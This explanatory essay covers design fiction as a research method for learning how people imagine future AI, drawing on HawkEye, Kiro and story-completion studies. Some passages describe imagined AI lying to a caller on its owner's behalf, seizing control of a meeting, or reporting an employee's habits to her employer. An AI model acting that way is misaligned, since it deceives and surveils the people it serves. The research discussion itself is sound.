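# Design fiction as a method for learning how people imagine future AI

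## What design fiction is and how it became a research method

Design fiction makes an invented technology concrete through an object, story, film or recording set in a fictional world, so that people can think about it. Designers and science-fiction writers developed it in the 2000s. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), which studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them, then adapted it to study other people's expectations. They give someone a brochure for a product that does not exist, or play a recording of a fictional assistant, and analyse the response. Many of these studies now concern artificial intelligence.

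Phones can already screen calls. A future household AI might go further by answering in its owner's voice, deciding who gets through and making promises on the owner's behalf. A design fiction about this AI would more likely be a slip of paper from the kitchen counter, dated 2036, than an essay. According to the slip, the owner's sister rang at 18:40, and the assistant told her the owner was resting and accepted her invitation for Sunday. Anyone who reads it starts to work out what sort of household this is and whether the sister knew she was talking to an AI.

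### Sterling, Bleecker and the diegetic prototype

In an interview with Slate (2012), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling defined design fiction as "the deliberate use of diegetic prototypes to suspend disbelief about change". "Diegetic" comes from film studies, where the diegesis is the world inside the film. A diegetic prototype is a technology that exists and works only inside a story. In a magazine article excerpted in Experientia's *Bruce Sterling on the value of design fiction (and some example videos)*, Sterling explained that "deliberate use" means only that people do it for a purpose, and that the prototypes are there to "imply a changed world". The kitchen slip, though small, implies a world where machines may speak for people on the phone and where somebody thought a written record of their calls was worth printing.

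Julian Bleecker, a designer and technologist, defined design fiction more simply as "making things that tell stories" in Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009), a post introducing his essay on the subject. Three years later, Sterling told Slate nearly the opposite, that it "tells worlds rather than stories". Designers argued over this for years, and many now combine an invented world with a plot.

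Bleecker's essay grew out of a paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who read science fiction alongside research on computers built into everyday surroundings. They argued that science fiction helps shape technology as well as anticipate it. Bleecker wanted to know how that happens, so that designers could do it on purpose. Accounts differ on who coined the term. In remarks posted by Near Future Laboratory (2025), Sterling credits Bleecker and says that before him nobody knew "how to do design fiction". *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Sterling's 2005 book *Shaping Things*.

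The phrase "diegetic prototype" comes from David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with film-makers. *The Future Is Now* (Kirby, 2010) opens with *Threshold*, a 1981 film in which a surgeon gives a young woman a permanent artificial heart. Eleven doctors advised the production, including Robert Jarvik, who modelled the film's heart on his own Jarvik-7. Surgeons in Utah implanted the Jarvik-7 in a living patient in December 1982. Kirby shows how the film addressed each public worry about such a device in turn. A donor heart fails, so the audience sees a need for an artificial one. The doctors assure the patient that she will be the same person. Then the surgeon switches the heart on, it whirrs, and a close-up shows blood moving through it.

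Unlike a real prototype, which can break down in front of investors, a diegetic prototype works every time, and the characters treat it as ordinary. Kirby calls these prototypes "pre-product placements" and notes that advocates of a technology avoid scenes that would make it look risky. Design fiction uses diegetic prototypes for another purpose, and might consist entirely of the sister's call, which someone promoting the phone assistant would cut. But the author still controls how the technology performs. This matters once the fiction becomes a research instrument, because a participant who hears the assistant handle a call smoothly has heard a demonstration that could not have failed.

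### How it differs from forecasts, user scenarios and science fiction

Design fiction describes a possible future without forecasting, for example, how many homes will have a phone assistant by 2036. *Expanding Modes of Reflection in Design Futuring*, by Kozubaev, Elsden and colleagues, connects it with futures studies, a field whose members compare alternative futures rather than predict one. Futures researchers often draw a cone that widens from the present, with probable futures near the centre and merely possible ones towards the edge. The paper likens a design fiction to one dot on this cone, examined in great detail. A future can be worth examining even if nobody expects it to happen. It is harder to know whether people's reactions to a design fiction match what they would later do.

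User scenarios are more closely related to design fiction. In *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI*, Houde, Liao and colleagues (2020) describe design scenarios, which are simple vignettes that illustrate the use of a technology still in development, as a predecessor. A scenario for the phone assistant would show it taking a delivery call while its owner is in the bath, and engineers would use the scenario to work out what to build. Someone writing a design fiction usually has no product to build and can spend time on people who are affected by the imagined product but didn't choose it.

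Sterling complains that science fiction film props show little evidence of design thinking, since nobody could manufacture them cheaply or maintain them easily. The design fictions he admires are mostly short videos of people using objects and services, without heroics. The two genres overlap, though, and his own example of a successful design fiction is the tablet computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He separates design fiction more strictly from hoaxes. Someone who persuades buyers that an imaginary bracelet cures cancer has committed fraud, whereas design fiction is not supposed to convince anyone that the thing exists.

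Speculative design is the wider practice of designing things to raise questions about possible futures rather than to sell products or solve problems. Its best-known advocates, Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, typically make polished objects and show them in gallery-like settings. Design fiction relies more on the story world around the object. HCI researchers do not keep the labels separate. Zhu, Chao and Fu (2024), in *How HCI Integrates Speculative Thinking to Envision Futures*, searched two databases for the phrase "Speculative HCI", found 97 papers up to 2022 and analysed 68 closely. Of those 68, 27 drew on all three of speculative design, design fiction and critical design (objects that question the assumptions behind ordinary products), while three drew on design fiction alone. The search phrase would have missed design fiction papers that never use the word "speculative", so the figures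 are better evidence of mixed vocabulary than of how common the method is.

### Probes, and the design fiction probe

The other half of the method came earlier, in *Cultural Probes* (Gaver, Dunne and Pacenti, 1999), which described a European Union project to give older people more presence in their communities. The project took place in a district of Oslo, a large planned estate near Amsterdam, and the village of Peccioli, outside Pisa. The designers lived elsewhere and were wary of arriving as well-funded experts with questionnaires, so they handed out envelopes as a kind of gift instead.

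Each envelope held eight to ten postcards with questions on the back, such as what the person disliked about Peccioli. It also held about seven maps, with stickers for marking places such as where people would go to be alone or where they would like to go but couldn't. One map was titled "if Peccioli were New York", and its stickers showed things ranging from the Statue of Liberty to people injecting drugs. The envelope also included a disposable camera with a list of pictures to take, including "something boring"; an album for telling one's story in six to ten pictures; and a diary for recording a week of television, radio and phone calls. People mailed each piece back when they finished it.

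A probe, in this sense, is material given to participants to draw out responses that direct questions would miss. Gaver and colleagues wanted "inspirational data" to stimulate their imaginations as designers, rather than an objective account of what older people needed. They wrote that they put little emphasis on precise analysis or controlled method.

Seventeen years later, Schulte, Marshall and Cox (2016) joined the two ideas in *Homes for life*. They studied smart houses for people with dementia, which monitor their residents constantly and respond automatically. Critics had attacked such houses on ethical grounds, but few were on sale and nobody knew much about their effects. The researchers gathered what was known and wrote a fictional account of one such house, from acquisition to end of use. They called it a "design fiction probe" and defined such probes as "critical narratives to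 elicit open-ended responses from potential future users of proposed technologies".

Noortman, Schulte and colleagues (2019) explain in *HawkEye* that design fictions had made difficult issues discussable, but mostly in exhibitions and academic papers, at a distance from the people who would live with the technology. Their version of the method combines a fiction, a probe that people can handle, and an empirical analysis of what people then say. They tried it by giving eight participants the control panel of an imaginary dementia-care home for three weeks.

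The empirical analysis departs from what Gaver's team did in 1999. They could use a postcard as a prompt for a design without explaining how they had interpreted it, but researchers who treat responses as data have to show how they got from the responses to the findings.

### Who writes the fiction and who responds

"Design fiction" refers to very different kinds of work. Some researchers write a fiction, such as a story about a phone assistant, and publish it in a paper as their own argument for readers to debate. Others show a finished fiction to participants and record what they say. Still others have participants write all or part of the fiction themselves. A fiction published without involving participants is evidence of what the researchers who wrote it imagine, so to learn how other people imagine AI, researchers have to show them a fiction or have them write one.

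Houde and colleagues had participants both read design fiction and invent their own in a single session. They interviewed six software engineers at IBM's research organisation, all experienced in AI, about malicious uses of generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, sound or images. For each of three short stories, the engineer read an opening set in 2020, invented a worst case for 2030, and then saw the researchers' own version of 2030. In one story, a website rewrites other people's novels so that customers can publish them as their own. In the researchers' 2030, unknown "authors" have flooded Amazon and the courts cannot help.

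While inventing their own futures, participants suggested that machine-written text might be better than human writing for some purposes. After reading the researchers' version, they talked about a slide into mediocrity, and several feared a loss of art. Six people are too few to measure anything, and everyone saw the researchers' ending after producing their own, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the subject a second time. Still, the most likely explanation is that the researchers' gloomy ending made the discussion more pessimistic. This effect can't be detected in a study that only shows people a fiction.

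### Why researchers use it for AI

When people are asked whether they would trust an AI to take their calls, most answer with their opinion of AI, because they have never used the system in question. Noortman and colleagues describe this problem in dementia care, where most earlier research had relied on focus groups and interviews with caregivers. Participants discussed smart homes in terms of privacy and autonomy as general principles, which gave designers few concrete insights. Someone holding the kitchen slip can say something more specific, for instance that the sister would have known at once, or that "resting" is what people say about someone who is ill.

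People also bring ideas about AI from films and the news, many of them about rescue or catastrophe. Kozubaev and colleagues argue that detailed, everyday fictions help people discuss futures between utopia and dystopia. That is a reasonable hope, but films such as *2001* will still influence how participants respond. The spread of chatbots has not removed the difficulty either. People who use one every day have experience to draw on, but they may judge an assistant in 2036 by the one on their phone.

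### The usual procedure

A study of the phone assistant might ask people whether it owes callers an announcement that it is an assistant, and who is responsible for the promises it makes. Such studies are often set about ten years ahead, so that participants can think beyond current products but still picture a home they recognise. With AI, the imagined future can arrive early. Houde's team set their fakes in 2030, and convincing generated text, audio and video were in wide use well before then.

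The material gathered for a design fiction can include existing products, research prototypes, laws, news reports and conversations with people who know the setting. For their study of AI in news apps, Kiskola and colleagues held two workshops of two hours, each with six or seven researchers, who worked from portraits of imaginary news readers, inspiration cards and a list of what AI could already do. The workshops produced 20 concepts. The first author then spent a week adding 23 more, so over half the concepts came from one person.

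The team turned that pool into twelve fictions, each an image of an app with a short story about its use, then cut and merged them to six. The hard decision is how much to specify. Noortman's team observed that probes work by leaving gaps for people to fill, while design fiction depends on detail, and too much detail leads the participant. The kitchen slip gives a time, a relative and the assistant's excuse, but leaves open whether the owner was really resting. The choice of what to depict matters just as much. A slip recording that the assistant had hung up on a fraudster would start a different conversation, and a careful team might make both slips.

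Participants may read the fiction, hear it, or live with it for weeks. Researchers normally tell them that it is invented. Noortman's team thought the ethical harm of concealing this would be too great, and that breaking the illusion would help people step back and reflect. When a study uses several fictions, their order can affect the answers, so Houde's team varied it between participants to keep novelty and tiredness from favouring one story.

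An open question, such as "What happened just before this note?" or "What does the sister do next?", lets the participant decide what the answer is about. Houde's team spent about 15 minutes on each story and asked seven questions, including whether the scenario was plausible, how it could be worse or better, and who should act on it. Their question "Is this a serious problem?" is less open because it introduces the idea that there is a problem.

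Most teams record and transcribe the sessions, then use some form of thematic analysis, in which they read the transcripts closely, label passages and group the labels into themes. Suppose one participant says of the slip, "She'd think I was avoiding her," and another says, "I wasn't resting, so now I've lied." An analyst might label the passages "caller feels avoided" and "assistant lies for owner", then group them under a theme such as "the owner answers for the assistant's manners". Another analyst could group them differently, which is one reason to have more than one. In Houde's study, two researchers reviewed the transcripts and recordings independently before combining their notes.

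A theme describes a concern that participants raised and how they reasoned about it. It doesn't estimate how common the concern is in the wider population, and its meaning depends on who took part. Kiskola's team showed their six news fictions to experts in journalism, media and technology, who feared that neither consumers nor AI would manage to balance engagement, objectivity and truth. This finding shows what experts expect of news readers, who might have answered differently themselves.

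## Fictional products that people try out: HawkEye and Kiro

Some researchers present a design fiction as a finished product, so that people respond as its users or buyers. Noortman and colleagues gave eight people HawkEye, a dementia-care panel, for three weeks and had them act as carers for a fictional woman. Ringfort-Felner, Laschke and colleagues (2022) advertised Kiro, a talking companion for drivers, on a website with a price and a pre-order option. HawkEye's participants knew that the woman did not exist, but most of the people who responded to Kiro thought it was real.

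### The written stories that led to HawkEye

HawkEye's most extreme feature, a house that can put medicine in its resident's tap water, comes from *Homes for life*, the written design fiction probe by Schulte and colleagues. In the same year, Schulte (2016) used a shorter story in *Using Design Fiction To Reflect on Autonomy in Smart Technology* to explore what would happen if a smart house's sensors were in a jacket instead of attached to the house.

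The narrator's father has dementia, doesn't want anyone monitoring him and has already hidden one set of sensors. He wears the jacket without understanding what it does. If he falls or leaves the house late at night, the jacket sends the narrator a message through his phone. Then he spills tea on the jacket and takes it to the cleaners, and the sensors stop working. No messages arrive, so the narrator assumes all is well. After learning what happened, the narrator decides to restart the argument about house sensors and win it.

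Readers can disapprove of this narrator without having to make the decision themselves, but HawkEye's participants had to make the same kind of decision every day, based only on a short printed report.

### Looking after Annie

Each participant received a box from a fictional company, HawkEye Technologies. According to the welcome letter, the company's database had matched them with Annie, who lived alone in one of its smart homes, too far away to visit. In the story, Annie had once been a close friend of the participant's family, had gone on holiday with them, and had baked cookies that the participant enjoyed. The box also held a brochure for volunteers, a file for reports and notes, and the control panel.

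In the researchers' imagined future, HawkEye Technologies saves money by replacing human carers with automation, but the law requires a person to take part in decisions about care. The company complies as cheaply as it can by recruiting remote volunteers, giving them very simple controls and leaving most of the detailed decisions to the house.

The panel had five knobs, for medication, visitors and callers, food, communication, and finding the way. Each went from 1, where the house gave no help, to 4, where it took over. With the medication knob at 2, the house reminded Annie to take her pills. At 3, a bracelet measured the medicine in her blood and adjusted the reminders, and at 4 the system could add medicine to the water. At 2, the communication knob offered phone contact with lonely residents of other smart homes, and at 4 it offered an AI companion. At 4, other knobs let the house turn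 away callers it classed as unwanted and keep Annie indoors after dark.

Once a day the panel printed a report on Annie in the form of a till receipt. Participants could then turn the knobs to influence the next day's report. The team had written all the reports in advance, so everyone followed the same story with small variations. Even the connection messages at start-up were fake. The researchers preferred a physical panel to a phone app because it would remind people of Annie and get their households talking about her.

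The researchers wrote the story to favor automation. The news about Annie improved when participants turned the knobs up. If they left the knobs alone, her symptoms gradually became more worrying, and some receipts included a recommendation for a higher setting. One participant raised the communication level, read the next day that Annie had received a call and was happy, and thought, "Oh, that worked." A real system might not help at all, so participants' willingness to turn up the knobs is poor evidence of how they would use one. Their objections are better evidence, because participants raised them even though the story was written to favor automation.

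Nine people agreed to take part, and one withdrew before starting. Noortman's team recruited them through its own social networks and chose people who knew something about dementia from caring, work or study. Six of the remaining eight were researchers or designers, which the team acknowledges as a likely source of bias. After the three weeks, the team interviewed each participant for 17 to 40 minutes.

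Most participants felt responsible for Annie and tried to act in her interest. One turned communication up to 4 because Annie was lonely and "I felt so sorry for her". But many were uncomfortable having so much control over someone they hardly knew. One described feeling like an instrument of the care. Another pointed out that the house could have carried out all its own recommendations without their help.

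Over the three weeks, the panel became part of daily life. One woman's partner didn't dare touch it, but would tell her when a receipt had come out and ask whether Annie had died. Another participant took it on holiday and asked her friends whether to change the settings. People wrote in their files that they wanted to ring Annie or visit her, which they could not do within the fiction.

Around the tenth day, a technical fault left the detailed readings off four participants' receipts. One of them wondered whether the researchers had done it on purpose, then realised that she had no other way of knowing whether Annie was all right. The sensors in Schulte's jacket also fail without warning, but readers of that story learn of the failure and its cause together, while this participant had to decide for herself what the missing readings meant.

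Participants did not always accept the system's advice. One saw a recommendation to raise the medication level although the same receipt showed that Annie was taking her pills. Another said that putting medicine in the tap water would be "a step too far", and a third could not really imagine it happening. The team kept logs of the controls but published no totals, so it is unclear whether people handed over more of Annie's care as the weeks went on.

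Noortman's team also had six HCI experts try the panel in pairs. They received a new receipt every three minutes and got through 10 to 14 days of Annie's life in an hour. The researchers then asked them about the experience and about design fiction as a research method. One expert said that having to act, and seeing the story change as a result, was more engaging than watching a video or reading a scenario. The pairs also made up more details about Annie's life than the people at home did, mostly because the people at home had nobody to do it with. One pair decided that Annie had gone out because she was making chili sauce for visitors and had forgotten the beans.

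### A passenger designed from psychotherapy

Kiro was a fictional assistant for social conversation in the car. Ringfort-Felner's team chose the car because many people drive alone and earlier research had found it a good place for serious talk. In 2022 the technology was not good enough for such conversations. Since then, Good Morning America has reported that Volkswagen has moved to put ChatGPT in its voice assistant, and Carscoops has reported that Nissan has announced an AI companion with a choice of personalities.

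The team based Kiro's character on two models of human relationships. Rainer Sachse's model lists six things that people want from others. Carl Rogers, who developed person-centred therapy, described three attitudes that make a relationship succeed. The designers gave Kiro a trait to match each of these nine wants and attitudes.

| Model | Need or attitude | What Kiro offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sachse | Recognition | Compliments on the driver's abilities and attractiveness, after a period of getting acquainted |
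| Sachse | Importance | Full attention, and a memory of past conversations that it brings up on later trips |
| Sachse | Reliability | Constant availability, and a display of its "thinking" about the next trip |
| Sachse | Solidarity | Advice and emotional support during the drive |
| Sachse | Autonomy | Suggestions, with acceptance of whatever the driver decides |
| Sachse | Boundaries | A portable device that the driver can leave at home |
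| Rogers | Empathy | An effort to understand the driver's values, wishes and fears |
| Rogers | Unconditional positive attention | Acceptance without judgement |
| Rogers | Congruence, or being genuine | A life story of its own, starting with its delivery to the buyer |

Kiro's physical design was based on the same list. The device was a puck just under five centimetres wide that hung from a key ring, and a moving light on top imitated eye contact. At home it sat in a charging station, which showed simple outlines of past and future conversations.

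Before building the website, the team surveyed six frequent drivers, found through the first author's relatives and acquaintances. It gave them a product description and asked them to imagine that they had already made several trips with Kiro. Their answers to seven questions, including "What do you like about Kiro?", yielded 50 positive statements. Because the survey asked for good experiences, this total doesn't measure how much people would like the product overall, but the statements show what they hoped it would be good for. One person wanted to use the drive to work to complain about a bad night's sleep, which didn't seem worth calling their girlfriend about. The same person imagined practising small talk to overcome shyness. Others expected Kiro to calm them before a presentation, or to discuss religion and politics with them.

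Some of these statements reappeared on the website as testimonials from satisfied customers. The seven-page site presented Kiro as the first product of Springfield Technology, a start-up in Dallas. It offered a "Social Car Companion Kit" for 309 euros, included answers to questions such as what to do if you lose your Kiro, and cited Sachse and Rogers on a page about the science.

### What drivers hoped for and what they objected to

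The team showed the website to a focus group of five car owners, aged 37 to 51, in a two-hour session modelled on market research. Three worried that somebody would steal or misuse their data, and others feared spying or manipulation. One wanted to know where Kiro's answers came from and what motivated them. Several saw no need for Kiro because they had friends, and one man wondered whether he should be ashamed of talking to "such a little thing" when he could ring his friends instead.

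The participants were far more positive about Kiro for other people than for themselves. They thought it might suit older people with few contacts, autistic people, or drivers bored on long journeys. When they imagined these users, their worries about data and manipulation faded. For themselves, they wanted help with parking, languages, recipes and scenic routes, and perhaps entertainment for the children in the back. All five could imagine trying Kiro once.

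The authors and their acquaintances shared the website on Facebook, LinkedIn and Xing, where it drew 57 likes, 10 shares and 9 comments. A discussion forum linked from the site produced another nine comments. An article in the German magazine Technology Review led to three comments and two private messages, and three organisations emailed the site. In total, there were about 26 written responses, some of which only offered a compliment or expressed interest.

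These responses were mostly friendly. People imagined Kiro guessing the song they were singing, discussing a podcast with them, or starting conversations between strangers sharing a car. Some were curious about what kind of being Kiro was. One asked whether hearing Kiro say "Alexa, play jazz" would make it seem more like a person or make the driver feel less in control. Another wondered if silences with Kiro would be awkward too. A reader of the magazine article made the harshest comment, asking, "Does it praise me? Does it worship me?" This reader thought such conversations would be unsafe while driving. Others replied that Kiro would make driving safer.

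Ringfort-Felner's team concluded that people accept Kiro as a conversation partner but not as a replacement for human company. This conclusion fits the survey and some of the online comments better than the focus group, where most participants wanted a practical assistant. The three sources are also hard to compare, because the survey asked for positive experiences and the online commenters chose to take part. The team treats the responses as indicative only.

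The team recommends building on qualities that machines can have and people mostly can't, such as endless patience and undivided attention, instead of imitating human conversation more closely. The survey supports this, since respondents valued a listener who never judged them. But the magazine reader was repelled by constant approval. The team attributes much of the resistance to an unknown manufacturer and an unfamiliar kind of product, but allows that some people may just prefer a practical assistant. Reactions to the website can't show which explanation is right, because nobody who read it ever spoke to Kiro.

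### What living with an object adds

A product page puts its readers in the position of customers. Kiro's focus group asked whether they needed the product, who made it, who else might want it and what their friends would think. Participants in HawkEye began with the product in the house and a woman depending on them, so they had to decide what to do about that day's receipt. They learned things about the role that would have been hard to predict from the brochure, such as how little they had to do and how much they relied on one piece of paper.

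The two studies can't show how much of this difference comes from the object, because they also differ in subject, participants and what people knew about the fiction. Neither team gave one group a product as an object and another group the same product as a web page. The expert sessions suggest that time accounts for only part of the difference, since experts speculated more about Annie's life in an hour with a partner than most people did alone in three weeks. But the longer stay brought in partners, friends and holidays, which the researchers had not planned for.

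A physical device also raises questions that a web page does not, such as where people put it. Noortman's team regretted not asking this, because a panel in the hallway might get less attention than one beside the bed. In *DataCrumb* (2026), three student households lived with a device that used lights, sound and a display to signal web tracking as it happened. One participant kept it in his bedroom. The researchers asked when people had noticed it most and whether it affected how they used their other devices, and they used its logs to interpret complaints about "constant" alerts. Unlike HawkEye, the device responded to real internet traffic, but researchers could collect the same information about a fictional product. It would help them tell whether someone had stopped worrying about Annie or had just moved the panel out of sight.

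### Whether realism requires misleading people

Noortman's team told participants that the story was fictional before they signed the consent form, and the box arrived a couple of days later. The researchers decided against using a chatbot or a hidden human to play Annie. People still became involved in the story, and evidently could find it distressing even though they knew it was fictional. One said there were moments when she almost forgot she was in a study. The ninth recruit, who had personal experience of dementia, withdrew after reading the letter and brochure because having the panel at home might be too emotional. The researchers offered contacts at support groups, but this person declined because they had family to turn to.

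Ringfort-Felner's team thought that people had to believe Kiro existed to voice their real concerns. The moderator told the focus group that Kiro already worked and would go on sale soon. At the end of the session she explained that it was a design fiction, and the group discussed how they felt about the deception. According to the team, the deception harmed nobody and the participants found the method interesting.

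The online deception was harder to undo. Nothing in the social media posts indicated that Kiro was fictional, and the website disclosed it only in its general terms and conditions. All three organisations that sent emails believed Kiro was real, and the researchers corrected them straight away. The researchers write that they debriefed every participant, but they describe no way of reaching people who had only seen a post.

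Coulton, Lindley and Akmal (2016) argue in *Does the search for plausibility lead to deception?* that the search for plausibility often does lead to deception, mainly because audiences trust familiar formats. Two of them had written a fictional research paper about retired police officers who fly drones to catch people who park illegally or don't clean up after their dogs. The paper had "design fiction" among its keywords and a statement in its conclusion that the project was invented, but the reviewers' comments showed that they had not fully understood this. Few visitors to a shop's website will find such a notice in the terms and conditions if academic reviewers can miss one in a paper.

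The prospect of publicity also tempts designers to present fictional products as real. In 2002 two designers exhibited a telephone implant for teeth, and a reporter lost interest on learning that it was only an idea meant to start a conversation. They told the next reporter that they might have it on sale within a year, and Time magazine later named it one of the year's best inventions. Coulton's team decided against making a fake Kickstarter page for an imaginary empathy detector because it considered this deliberately deceitful, but it posted promotional videos without labelling them as fiction. The team then had great difficulty persuading a film-maker that it did not intend to build the device.

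Researchers can also disclose some facts while withholding others. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of a working chatbot, participants knew from the start that they would talk to an AI that mimicked human behaviour. The researchers kept its conversational strategies secret until an interview, where they revealed them in stages, and then let people withdraw their data. In a study like Kiro, researchers could warn participants at the start that some information about the product would be held back until the end.

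Kiro's team may not have gained much by misleading people. One of the HawkEye experts, who knew that everything was invented, read the welcome letter and asked, "How do they know that I like her cookies?" The focus group's fears about spying and data may therefore not have depended on believing in the company. Belief does allow people to act as customers, and one of the three emails was an order for Kiro from a user-research company that wanted the device for presentations and workshops with its clients.

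## Unfinished stories about AI that participants complete

HawkEye's participants could turn five knobs, but Noortman's team had written every report on Annie in advance. Other researchers write only the beginning of a story and let participants decide what the AI does and what happens to the people around it. Psychologists call this method story completion and used it for decades before anyone applied it to AI.

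### Where the method came from

*Story completion*, by Clarke, Braun and colleagues, traces the method to projective tests such as the Rorschach inkblots. Clinicians showed patients something ambiguous, on the theory that patients would read their own feelings into it, including feelings they didn't know they had or wouldn't admit to. In work published in 1972, the American psychologist Matina Horner applied the idea to ambition. She gave female undergraduates the opening of a story in which Anne comes top of her medical school class after the first term's exams. Male undergraduates got the same sentence about John. The great majority of the men wrote happily about John's success, while 65% of the women seemed troubled or confused by Anne's.

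Horner concluded that women are motivated to avoid success because it conflicts with femininity. But the women completed stories about Anne and the men completed stories about John, so the difference between their stories might reflect how women felt about success or what people in general at the time expected to happen to a successful woman.

In 1995 Celia Kitzinger and Deborah Powell, two British psychologists, used two versions of an unfinished story so that they could separate the effect of the writer's sex from that of the character's. In the first version, John has been going out with Claire for over a year when he finds out that she is "seeing someone else". The second version swaps their roles. Women and men completed both versions, producing 116 stories. When they described the couple's relationship, 70% of the women mentioned love, trust or honesty, compared with 8% of the men.

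Kitzinger and Powell argued that researchers can read such stories as evidence of the writer's own psychology or of ideas available to anyone in the writer's culture. The choice matters a great deal for AI, because participants have no experience of the assistants of 2050 and may draw instead on films about them, which nearly everyone has seen.

### Stopping the story at a decision

In *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, IBM researchers Liao and Muller (2019) adapted unfinished stories to find out which values an AI system should respect. Engineers can take values from ethical theory, or have a system learn them from people's choices in dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where someone must decide which people a runaway vehicle will kill. Liao and Muller considered both approaches too general for a specific product such as a childcare robot, and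 proposed asking the people the product would affect. Their participatory design fictions each have a setting, one or more characters with a worry or a wish, and an AI system. The story stops at a decision, which the participant makes for the character.

In the example story "The Nanny Bot", two parents have been on leave with their new baby, Ariel, and must go back to full-time work. Their hours are unpredictable, so they need someone who can cover an extra hour or two at the end of the day. They visit the Bot Store's website, copy the specifications of their close friends' nanny robot and begin to adjust them, looking at options such as personality, skin colour and gender. The participant writes what happens next. The story then ends with a prewritten paragraph in which the parents accept their friends' settings for everything else and look forward to the robot's arrival.

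One participant might have the parents spend the whole evening on a guarantee that the robot will never be late, an ending that puts accountability first. Another might have them change the robot's language so that it sings to Ariel in her grandmother's language, which would suggest that family tradition matters most. A third might remove a setting that lets the robot take Ariel outdoors without asking, which would limit its autonomy. A participant who left all the friends' settings alone might trust the friends or simply not be interested, so the researcher would have to ask.

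Liao and Muller's participants raised accountability (the robot should be "punctual" and "never have accidents") and family tradition, including language and habits. They also wanted the robot to encourage the child to interact with others. They differed widely on how much autonomy the robot should have and how much privacy the family needed. The evidence is slight because it comes from only six volunteers and a short group workshop. The workshop group listed the options the Bot Store should offer, because its members might never have agreed on one robot.

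In the opening, Ariel's parents have already decided to buy a robot, and the last paragraph says they are excited about it, so a participant who thinks no robot should look after a baby has no obvious place to say so. In another of the stories, the owner of an apple orchard must choose between robot pickers and migrant workers. Participants objected to the choice itself, and one suggested employing people to pick the most expensive varieties and using robots for the others. Answers like this are useful because they show that the researchers had framed the decision too narrowly.

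### 149 stories about voice assistants

*All Rise for the AI Director* (Cambre, Reig and colleagues, 2020) used the method on a larger scale and left the story much more open. Its five openings are all set in 2050 and end with the words "The voice assistant...". In the home version, Sam comes back from work and finds Jamie in the living room. In the others, Sam signs in at the doctor's for a yearly checkup, walks nervously into a classroom at a new high school, joins the weekly meeting at work, or takes the subway home with Jamie. The researchers chose both names because they suit any gender.

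The researchers recruited participants in October 2019 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and offered 10 dollars an hour. Participants had to be adults whose first language was English, and about two-thirds came from the United Kingdom. The researchers gave each person one opening at random and asked them to spend ten minutes on the story and to name the assistant. Participants then answered the question "Would you like to live in this future?" on a five-point scale and explained their answer. The stories ranged from 25 to 518 words, with a median of 175.

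Three of the researchers drafted a set of labels from ten stories and refined it on ten more, ending up with 23 labels. Each then labelled the other 129 stories independently, and they discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

The researchers judged 56 stories negative in tone, 17 positive and 76 neutral or ambiguous. Sixty-six writers said they would probably or definitely not want to live in the future they had described, and 47 said they would. The assistants almost always understood speech perfectly, unlike real assistants in 2019. In 41 stories the assistant controlled other devices, and in 27 it could take readings from people's bodies, such as their heart rate. It malfunctioned in 17 stories, was a deliberate villain in 15 and came to the rescue in six.

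Many of the assistants are perfect servants. In one story, a household can no longer imagine managing without its walking, talking helper, which meets every wish like a butler, although the law gives assistants the same mental status as people. Other assistants direct people. In the story that gave the paper its title, the main assistant at a meeting announces that she will be in charge, and the staff unplug her. A second voice then orders everyone to rise for the AI Director, and they begin to stand as a small robot comes in. In another office story, a woman loses her job because her home assistant has told her employer how she spends her time.

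The researchers published the counts for each opening, which show how much the assistant's role depended on the setting. A story can appear in several columns.

| Opening | Stories | Assistant serves the main characters | Assistant manages people | Assistant does a person's job | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 28 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Doctor's office | 30 | 2 | 9 | 25 | 10 |
| School | 33 | 6 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
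| Work | 31 | 5 | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Subway | 27 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Participants seem to have given the assistant whatever job the setting suggested. It became a servant at home, a nurse or receptionist at the doctor's, and often the teacher at school. Assistants managed people in 50 of the 149 stories, but this total depends heavily on the researchers' choice of settings. If all five openings had been set in the home, very few assistants would have been managers. The share of negative stories varied little between settings, from 33% to 44%, and stories about servants were about as negative as stories about managers.

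The labels for the assistant's role are less reliable than the labels for tone. Before their discussion, the three researchers' agreement was 0.74 for negative tone and 0.44 for whether the assistant managed people, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, inconsistent labelling is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 1 in 28 at home and 18 in 31 at work.

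### Futuristic autobiographies and robots made of Play-Doh

Participants can also tell a story about themselves instead of a stranger. Cheon and Su (2018) took this approach in *Futuristic Autobiographies* to learn what participants valued in relation to robots. In a futuristic autobiography, the researcher supplies the opening situation, and the participant tells it as an episode from their own future life. The researchers first used the method in interviews. In *I Beg to Differ* (2019), Cheon, Sher and colleagues used it in five workshops with 25 students. They mixed designers with engineers, and robotics novices with people who had experience, hoping that their values would clash.

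Each workshop lasted about two and a half hours. After a warm-up on robotic pets, the students spent 10 to 15 minutes writing about a robot that their future neighbourhood shared, and had to include one dramatic moment. They then modelled some part of the story in Play-Doh and wire. Next, they formed groups of two or three, and each group wrote a new story and built a new model.

The researchers had hoped for arguments but mostly found "soft conflicts", brief and friendly disagreements that people settled or dropped. People easily settled questions of appearance and function. Zack wanted their robot to have wheels, but Kyle pointed out that it would have to climb stairs, so they designed a large robot on wheels that carried small ones with legs. Aaron wanted a robot that looked human and Rose did not, and the one they designed had arms and fingers for housework and a flower on its head.

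The group left one moral question unanswered. Oscar suggested that people who needed to vent their anger might beat up a robot instead of a person. Alex replied that punching bags exist for that. Oscar then said that the robot would be "kind of alive" and would feel scared. Alex remarked that this had got dark fast, and the group moved on. Across the workshops, disagreements like this did not show in the finished models, but the researchers could study them because they had recorded the groups' conversations.

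Cheon and colleagues suspect that the freedom to invent anything made people reluctant to criticise each other's ideas. The students also had nothing at stake, since nobody was going to build the robot. Residents deciding whether to buy one for their own street might have objected to Oscar's suggestion.

Building models brought out details that participants had left out of their writing. The written stories rarely described what the robot looked like, while the models were mostly about its appearance. One student said that when she wrote about a flying robot, she did not need to think about how it flew. The materials could also mislead people. Two students making a gym robot rejected weight training partly because the robot was metal and might hurt someone, although the only metal was the wire in their model.

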